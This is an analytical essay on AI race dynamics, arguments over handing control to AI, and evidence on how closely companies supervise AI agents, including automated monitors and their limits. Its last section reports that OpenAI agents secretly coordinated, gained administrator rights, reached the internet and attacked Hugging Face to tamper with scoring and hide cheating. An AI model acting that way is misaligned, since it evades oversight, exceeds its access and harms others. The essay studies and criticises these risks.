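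The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped. It would also be more likely to escape, because gaining a decisive advantage before rivals could catch up or intervene would require very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

The last danger is a coup at home by the people who control the system, which they would have built quickly, secretly and without asking the public. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers as barriers that a state has to overcome in turn. If it had an 80% chance of overcoming each one, it would get past all three only about half the time.

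Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivalry between states over superintelligence is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs they use as an illustration, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so. Inspections could therefore miss a good deal and still make a treaty worthwhile. Inspections often fail in arms control because they reveal military secrets, but Katzke and Futerman expect fewer problems here because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are easy to see, and no country's economy would depend on it yet. But companies build their most advanced models to sell them, so a superintelligence project may look much like ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspections would become harder if better algorithms let developers use smaller data centres.

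Their own example shows how a state could accept all this and still race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control or dominate the world, and it considers both equally disastrous. It goes ahead because doing so halves the danger to its survival. Stopping would be better only if a treaty or other measure could bring the risk from China below 10%. Racing is therefore self-defeating for states that can persuade each other to stop, but not necessarily for one that can't. The danger to democracy may not deter leaders either, since they might expect to hold the power themselves.

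In *Against Racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of a race consider too few dangers. An AI system could seize power, people could misuse an obedient one, or a frightened rival could start a war. Smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, and people could gradually give up power to systems that always obeyed. If each of these five dangers had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. Making AI obedient would prevent only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create however fast AI improves.

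Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the idea that safety research can keep up while the leading developer races. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Very fast progress might give the leader a huge advantage over its rivals, but they reply that someone must stay in control of the AI to use that advantage, and fast progress makes this less likely.

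They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because states are more likely to race when their rivals race than when their rivals hold back. This is a good reason to seek an agreement first, but it won't persuade the governments most likely to race, which are those that believe their rival is already committed.

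### What the winner does next

Even a state that won the race safely would have to decide how to use its lead. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen imagines the United States building human-level AI a year or two before China. China then starts a crash programme, because it now knows that this can be done and has something to copy. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, share its technology to buy China off, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China catches up. Branwen doubts that any government would take the steps needed to keep its lead, just as the United States never followed the mathematician John von Neumann's suggestion to bomb Moscow. He doesn't accept that the government could simply ask the AI what to do, because the AI may only suggest plans that the government has already rejected.

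The lead might not last a year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that developers should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence that was still improving, and American developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

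Branwen's question is hard to answer for anyone racing to dominate the world. It is much easier for a company, which could earn a fortune in a year even if everyone then caught up. A government that only fears coming second can answer it too, because it would be content to end up level with its rival. His argument therefore removes world domination as a reason to race, but not profit or the fear of coming second.

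### Leaders who trust their own control

The risk of losing control deters only people who think it could happen to them. If the American government in Katzke and Futerman's example put its own risk at 1% instead of 10%, it would go ahead even if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence were only 2%. The Chinese government could be just as confident about its own project. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, but a leader who disagrees with him has little reason to wait.

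Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism could also mislead such a leader. They think people can control AI partly because they don't expect it to become superintelligent. An official who combined their confidence about control with a belief in decisive military advantage would have a strong argument for racing, though neither view supports racing on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with the opposite one can produce an inconsistent position.

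Companies can make the same mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a great deal if their systems escaped, yet both plan to automate their research, as Piper describes. They presumably expect to remain in control. The commercial incentive to keep oversight makes it unlikely that a developer would knowingly build a superintelligence it couldn't stop. It offers much less protection against a developer that wrongly believes it can stop its system, and it gives owners no reason to prevent harm beyond what they themselves could lose.

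## The argument that belief in inevitability matters more than incentives

Owners have good reasons to keep the power to stop a superintelligence, and giving it up would save them almost nothing. They might still give it up if they thought they would inevitably lose it, or that the system would use it better than they could. Some critics of the AI companies think many developers hold one of these beliefs. On this view, developers are moving toward handing over control because of what they believe, and when they blame profit and competition, they are partly excusing a choice.

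### The silent consensus

The most common name for this belief, the "silent consensus", comes from Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and now works at OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. He used the phrase in a lecture at Harvard in October, where he said that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses people and takes increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this belief because they find that future inevitable, whether or not they find it good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the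 views are Ball's own.

Ball says he despises the consensus. He argues that if someone had described today's AI systems to its supporters five or ten years ago, they would probably have expected far more unemployment and far less human control than there is now. This is a fair criticism of their timing, but they could still be right about the outcome, since companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

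Ball, who named the silent consensus, thinks belief is only part of the problem. He conceded that if companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by people, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window". Competition would then decide the matter, whatever anyone believed. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) also warned that governments with automated armies and revenue from data centres may no longer need their citizens' cooperation, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues argue.

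The writer Ruxandra Teslo heard the same belief from a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He said permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point." He still thought it was better than everyone dying.

His remark combines the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built with the claim that people can't stay in charge once it exists. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that AI will keep improving and that people will stay in control of it. Others may support a ban on superintelligence because they think nobody could control it.

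### How a belief can decide what a developer does

The LessWrong post's example of two rivals shows how much the first claim can matter when the incentives stay the same. At a 20% chance of losing control, a developer expects to lose less by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to hold back too. If it thinks the likelihood is 50%, it expects to lose 1.3 by holding back and 1.4 by building, so it holds back. If it is certain its rival will build, it expects to lose 2.6 by holding back and 1.8 by building, so it builds. When both developers are certain of this, both build, which makes their predictions correct.

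Belief in inevitability is not always an excuse. Suppose a developer has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could start the race. If each is about 85% likely to hold back, there is a 44% chance that all five will. A cautious developer could reasonably doubt that its rivals are even that likely to hold back.

Inevitability becomes an excuse when people treat an outcome they help decide as already settled. The man Teslo spoke to could not stop superintelligence by resigning, but the staff and managers of a handful of companies could stop it together, at least for a time.

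Teslo has also said that some builders want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*). This fits the race argument at least as well as the argument about belief, since someone convinced that a handover was good would not want anyone to prevent it.

### People who think a handover would be good

Some people think superintelligence without human oversight would be good, a view critics call "handoverism". In a handover, people survive and may live comfortably, but an AI decides the direction of their civilisation. Teslo distinguishes this view from "successionism", the much rarer view that AI may replace humanity altogether.

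Teslo's main example is an essay by Scott Alexander, who is widely read in Silicon Valley. The essay describes several versions of a handover. As she reads him, he prefers the one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it fully shares their values, and then let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo replies that it's unclear how people could ever satisfy themselves of that. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She points to *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, for a more concrete account of a handover.

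Nobody knows how many people hold this view. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with higher support inside the companies. This is one observer's impression, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. The number also depends on what counts as support. A researcher who expects a handover and dreads it might agree with one who hopes for it that a handover should happen if the alternative is extinction.

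### The quarrel over Anthropic

Whether people should give up control to AI became a public dispute between companies on 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic listed its shares. The Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep it. These employees reason that once an AI system can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once the cars are safer.

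The comparison works only up to a point. People broadly agree on how to measure whether a car is safe, and a city can take the cars off the road if they start to crash more often. They don't agree on how to measure whether a society is well run, and they might not be able to reverse a handover.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI.
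- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people.
- In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. He added that they might derive this from human values.

He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

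Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He wrote that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern but was open to letting it do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks.

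Most of those remarks are compatible with his denial, because an AI system that makes a medical decision isn't governing anyone. Governing and doing a task are hardest to tell apart in AI research. An AI system that leads a research project is doing a task, but if the project is to build the next model, it also helps decide what will succeed it. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wrote that people should keep meaningful supervision over that work. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times.

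The critics of Anthropic's supposed view work at competing companies. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Ball works for Altman. Mills also reported that some AI leaders privately worry that such talk feeds the public backlash against their industry, which gives them a commercial reason to disown it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he said that they repeat slogans about human control without making their products any different. Amodei also had commercial reasons to deny the report, because Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday.

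Outside observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei. Williams does not, because he thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and because other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams had already attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members in AI safety. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) called the movement too close to AI companies and too open to handing them the future.

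Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also opposes a handover, found that the denial matched all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of. The closest thing to a contradiction was a company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traced it to a 2023 deck and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Both observers could be largely right if Amodei opposes a handover and some of his colleagues favour one. In that case, the important question is which of them makes the decisions.

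The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks this quarrel misses the point. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he writes that all these executives are racing to build machines that replace people, and that "no one voted for this". If Lovely and Amodei are right that the companies profess different beliefs but build much the same things, this is evidence against the strongest version of the belief argument. Something the companies share must explain what they build. It could be a private belief in inevitability, but it could just as well be the incentives.

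### Companies without another plan

A company might also end up with a handover it doesn't want because it has prepared nothing else. Mowshowitz sums up the situation as "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that most AI companies and their leaders know people don't want a handover but have no better idea of how to live with superintelligence. He has looked at the alternatives people suggest and thinks each is either worse or too unstable to last.

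Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has publicly disavowed the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, goes further and describes how people might stay in control. They would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead that badly behaved ones never become powerful enough to endanger the world. But Barak thinks developers will quickly lose control on their current path. His approach would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post on this excellent for its type, but thinks it also shows there is no plan.

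Mowshowitz knows of only one better alternative to a handover, which is not to build superintelligence. His argument is strong against a company that promises to keep people in charge but can't explain how. It is weaker as a proof that nobody can keep people in charge, because few people have spent long on the problem and he judges only the proposals he has seen. He also assumes that the systems will be far beyond human understanding, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

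If he is right, a company can bring about a handover without believing in one, by building superintelligence and putting off the decision about who will be in charge. Profit and competition are enough to explain that delay. They explain less well why people who think they have no safe plan would keep building, unless those people also think somebody else would build superintelligence anyway.

### Whether competition selects the believers

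Belief and incentives may not be separate causes. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle. But he considers being "agi pilled", or convinced that very capable AI is coming and acting on that belief, the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades. Whatever their original goals, he wrote, organisations end up bringing that future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

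Suppose that organisations that hand most of their work to AI grow by 50% a year, while the others grow by 20%. If the first kind starts with a tenth of the economy, it will have just over half after ten years. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or thinking that a handover would be good. Yet most leaders of the most successful organisations would favour giving AI more to do, and an observer might conclude that this belief was driving events.

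This is a serious objection to the belief argument, but it proves less than roon suggests. Competition rewards what an organisation does, whatever its leaders think about humanity's future. A company can hand all its programming to AI to save money and still insist that people choose its next model, and that requirement would hardly slow its growth. Roon also judges by the organisations that succeeded, but plenty of people equally convinced about AI must have founded companies that failed.

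Some evidence suggests that AI leaders' beliefs came before their commercial interests. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings about AI before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to a company. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. So commercial interest didn't create the fear of AI. But believing that superintelligence is dangerous is different from believing that it is inevitable. The leaders' history could also reflect selection, because someone who thought superintelligence was impossible would be unlikely to found a company to build it.

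### Technologies that people held back

If people had always built whatever was useful and possible, it would be reasonable to treat superintelligence as inevitable too. The research group AI Impacts has looked for exceptions, meaning technologies that people held back although somebody had strong reasons to pursue them. It calls these "resisted technological temptations", and its cases include nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

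Such cases show that a technology won't necessarily spread just because the potential gain is large, but not how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers went looking for successes. The restraint is also often partial. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany still achieved its aim, which was to get rid of its own reactors. With superintelligence, one country going ahead might defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

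Human reproductive cloning is a clearer case of worldwide restraint. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, but no one is confirmed to have cloned a human. Many countries prohibit it, and most scientists find it repugnant. But few people would gain much from it. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other. The case refutes the idea that people do everything technology allows, but it resembles AI very little, because no company expects to earn trillions of dollars from human cloning and no army fears that an enemy will use it.

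Biological weapons resemble AI more, because states did compete to develop them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government admitted the breach only in 1992. The treaty did not require routine inspections, and weapons work could pass for ordinary medical research.

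The Soviet breach weakens the hope that a promise will stop a state from building superintelligence, since AI research is also easy to present as harmless. But the breach didn't make the United States restart its own programme. The United States felt safe without one because it had nuclear weapons and regarded biological weapons as unreliable. A government that believed superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage would feel less safe about a rival building it in secret. However, training a leading AI model takes huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory.

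### A race against a rival who was not there

A mistaken belief can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American officials feared a "missile gap". Some estimates gave the Soviet Union hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, and the United States sped up its own missile programmes. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four, fewer than the United States had.

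A government has to guess how capable a rival's best unreleased AI system is, much as American officials had to guess at missiles they couldn't see. The race with China that politicians in Washington describe may rest on similar guesses. Satellite photographs helped correct the missile estimates, but AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last longer.

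The missile gap also supports the belief argument less than it first seems to. The Air Force, which would operate many of the new missiles, produced some of the highest estimates, and Kennedy gained votes by repeating the alarm. People who stood to benefit from the belief had less reason to question it. After the new estimate corrected the mistake, the United States continued the build-up because by then officers, politicians and manufacturers had their own reasons to continue it. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

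### What the belief argument predicts

The belief argument is useful only if it predicts something that an account based on incentives does not. Whether it does depends on which belief developers hold:

| Situation | Developers who follow incentives | Developers who think a handover is inevitable | Developers who think a handover is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing stops being profitable for everyone | They stop | They stop once they trust that others have | They look for a way to continue |
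| One developer has a lead that nobody can close | It spends more time on safety | It spends more time on safety, but little on keeping people in charge | It checks the AI's values and then hands over |
| Keeping the choice of the next model costs almost nothing | They keep it | They let it become a formality | They give it up |

Developers who think a handover is inevitable behave much like those who follow incentives. The main difference is that evidence could change their behaviour even if the payoffs stayed the same, whereas someone simply following the money would continue until slowing down became profitable. If several companies agreed to slow down and kept to the agreement, that would refute the belief that nobody can stop, and some people who had joined the race only out of resignation might then refuse to take part.

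Developers who think a handover is good are the more worrying group for human oversight. Fines, inspections and treaties would slow them down but wouldn't change what they want, and they are the only group in the table that would knowingly give up the choice of the next model when they could easily keep it. There is little public evidence that such people run any of the leading companies. Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject a handover in public, and the claim that Amodei favors one is based on inferences from his writing, statements by his colleagues and accounts from unnamed employees.

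## Evidence on whether dispensing with oversight pays

In a direct test, two similar groups of companies would use the same AI system, one supervising it closely and the other hardly at all. After a few years, researchers would compare their profits, counting the cost of any accidents. The published figures measure related things, such as how often people approve an agent's actions, how good its finished work is and how much it speeds up research. Many of these figures come from companies that sell AI. Figures on ordinary customers may also be a poor guide to developers, because developers lose more time to human review when they use AI to build more AI.

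### How closely customers supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on customers. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from its programming agent, Claude Code, and others from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt Claude during a turn, a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or has to stop.

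| Claude Code users | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | more than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but step in more often while Claude works. Anthropic concludes that they still oversee the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, though Anthropic sells the agents and has an interest in saying so. Interruptions in 9% of turns show that someone was watching those turns, but possibly nobody was watching the rest. The group of experienced users may also exclude people who quit after a bad experience with automatic approval.

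The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In the autumn of 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly. One of Anthropic's models could by then complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Those five hours are a person's working time, not Claude's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, Anthropic thinks users gave its agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. If unsupervised agents had been much more profitable, customers would have had a strong reason to close that gap, although they may just have needed time to learn what the agents could do. Today's models are also far more capable than those in the study.

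In a sample of about a million actions that agents took through the API, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake. The figures therefore show customers relaxing their supervision mostly where errors are easy to fix, and they are weak evidence about supervision at a bank or a power grid.

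People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may do more of the complex tasks. Complex tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but the result should worry anyone who expects companies to keep checking where it matters most, because a company that checked selectively to avoid losses would be unlikely to check the simplest work most.

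Some of the remaining supervision also depends on the agent. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when Claude is unsure what the user wants, but they would give no protection against a system that was hiding something.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users asked to approve each action stop looking closely at what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But tired reviewers catch fewer errors. In the earlier break-even example, a $20 review prevented $40 of losses because reviewers caught 80% of errors. If they catch only 30%, the review prevents $15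 of losses, less than it costs. Approving everything without looking is therefore the least profitable form of oversight and the easiest for a company to drop.

### What the agents' work is worth

Agents have become much better at finishing whole jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

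Even at a 41.3% success rate, a client who accepted every project without inspecting it would get about 1.4 substandard results for each good one. If inspecting a result costs $30 and accepting a substandard one costs $200, each inspection prevents $117 of losses on average, and inspection pays for itself until the success rate reaches 85%. Agents could reach that level soon if progress continues at a similar rate. But this client inspects only the finished work and has no reason to follow every step, so the index already offers some support for no longer requiring approval of individual actions.

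Other tests suggest that unsupervised AI work isn't yet good enough. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

GitHub's experience shows how profitable supervised agents can be. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how the company, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer, backed by a team, directed most of the work and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

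Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year and the old method would have taken ten engineers 18 months, or $4.5 million. With AI, GitHub would have paid $120,000 for the AI and $87,500 for the engineer, saving about $4.3 million. Doing without the engineer would have added only 2% to that saving. If five colleagues had also worked on the project full-time, doing without all six people would have added about 14% to the smaller saving.

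The engineer's cost matters more when a competitor has the same AI. Both companies get the large saving, and may pass most of it on to customers through lower prices. They then compete on the remaining cost of about $207,500, 42% of which is for the engineer. A rival that could do the job equally well without an engineer would have a real advantage. The GitHub project doesn't show that anyone could do so, but competition can increase the pressure to remove people even though most of the profit came from adding AI.

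Surveys of companies are also inconclusive. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 80% of organisations reported measurable economic returns from agents. The questions differ, because a project can earn back its cost without visibly changing a whole company's profit, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a high figure. The flat share in McKinsey's survey does show that more capable agents don't automatically raise profits. The cost of supervising them may be one reason, but slow reorganisation and competition that passes the savings on to customers could explain it just as well.

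Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. This is strong evidence that more capable AI earns more, but no evidence that unsupervised AI earns more than supervised AI. In Anthropic's sample, a person was usually involved in the actions of the agents customers were paying for. If anything, the growth shows that developers can earn a lot without asking customers to give up supervision.

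### How much of AI research AI does

AI has taken over work much faster inside the companies developing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

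Anthropic rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). On this scale, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where AI and people collaborate, and none was fully autonomous. The 26% therefore measures how much work people have delegated, and all of that work still has a human supervisor, at least nominally.

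Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including chat messages, into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Models may overrate their own contribution or miss work that isn't recorded in writing, such as two researchers deciding in conversation to abandon a project. But even if the error were large, the rise since February would probably still be steep.

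Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, used the 26% figure in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) presents it as part of the evidence that AI's capabilities are outpacing its alignment. The figure supports the point about capabilities, but whether supervision has become worse depends on what the supervisors do. Anthropic published some unusually concrete numbers on this.

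An automated monitor checks what the agents are about to do and can block it. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Other software examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

At Anthropic, software does nearly all of the monitoring, and a person reads about one in 2,000 of the transcripts it flags. This could still be effective if the software reliably ranks the most serious cases first. The published numbers don't include how many serious cases it misses, and a low count of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions. The numbers do show that a company can cut human attention to a tiny fraction of its agents' work without openly giving up the power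 to intervene.

Supervision may be weaker when AI companies use their own models internally. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not deployed safeguards on these models. A company also has commercial reasons to keep its best model internal. According to a report on internal use, summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the model can do the work of scarce and expensive researchers and speed up development of the next model, while competitors and outside overseers can't see it. This incentive is stronger evidence of pressure against public oversight than of pressure against the company's own control, since the company can still see the model.

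### Whether AI research goes faster

Delegating research benefits a developer only if it produces better models sooner. The evaluation group METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

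METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many tests, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

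Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, that would mean Anthropic's models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI weren't helping.

According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers see "signs of life". So a developer has gained a great deal of speed with human researchers still in charge. METR's result is good evidence that developers benefit from using AI to assist research, but it doesn't show how much more they would gain by removing the people.

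A note by Thomas Kwa, published by METR (2026) in July, gives a rough idea of where such a gain might come from. Anthropic had reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output then grows by a factor of

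8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

If coding had taken only 30% of the time, the factor would be about 1.9. Kwa assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old and notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion.

In this model, people's other work keeps output growth well below the eightfold growth in code. If AI sped up that work eightfold too, output would grow eightfold, to 2.8 times as much as with faster coding alone. Most of that extra gain would come from handing research decisions to AI, and less from dropping checks. Those decisions include what to try next, and Anthropic's own assessment was that Claude's judgement about goals had large gaps. A company that let Claude decide anyway would run more experiments, but many of them might not be worth running.

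The evidence is clearest for the review of individual code changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic considers its overloaded human reviewers a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. Yet according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both can be right if Anthropic automates review when it becomes too slow, as it has started to do. The economic argument against oversight predicts this change for the approval of individual actions.

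There is much less evidence about the choice of the next model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. People at Anthropic were still judging the risk, and outside experts with the same information might have judged it differently. This supports having an outside check on the owner, but gives no sign that the owner gains by leaving the decision to an AI system.

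### What the attack on Hugging Face cost

The clearest case of how weak oversight can harm a developer is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety traces it to May, when agents in separate security tests began leaving messages for one another, apparently after OpenAI's staff failed to give a model access to a file it needed. OpenAI didn't notice. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal outage, and OpenAI discovered they had gained administrator rights. It withdrew those rights, fixed the weakness and continued training. Within days the agents had set up another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

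Two later investigations, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that more than 1,200 agents coordinated their work and more than 700 took part in the attack, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. The investigations also found that the agents mainly sought to tamper with the automated scoring, to hide that they had already found out how to cheat. Early accounts had said that they were after the answers to a test.

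OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack. Hugging Face overcame it only because many of the agents stopped running. The investigators thought OpenAI had probably ended their tests without knowing what the agents were doing. People could still stop the system, and stopping it seems to have worked, but more or less by accident.

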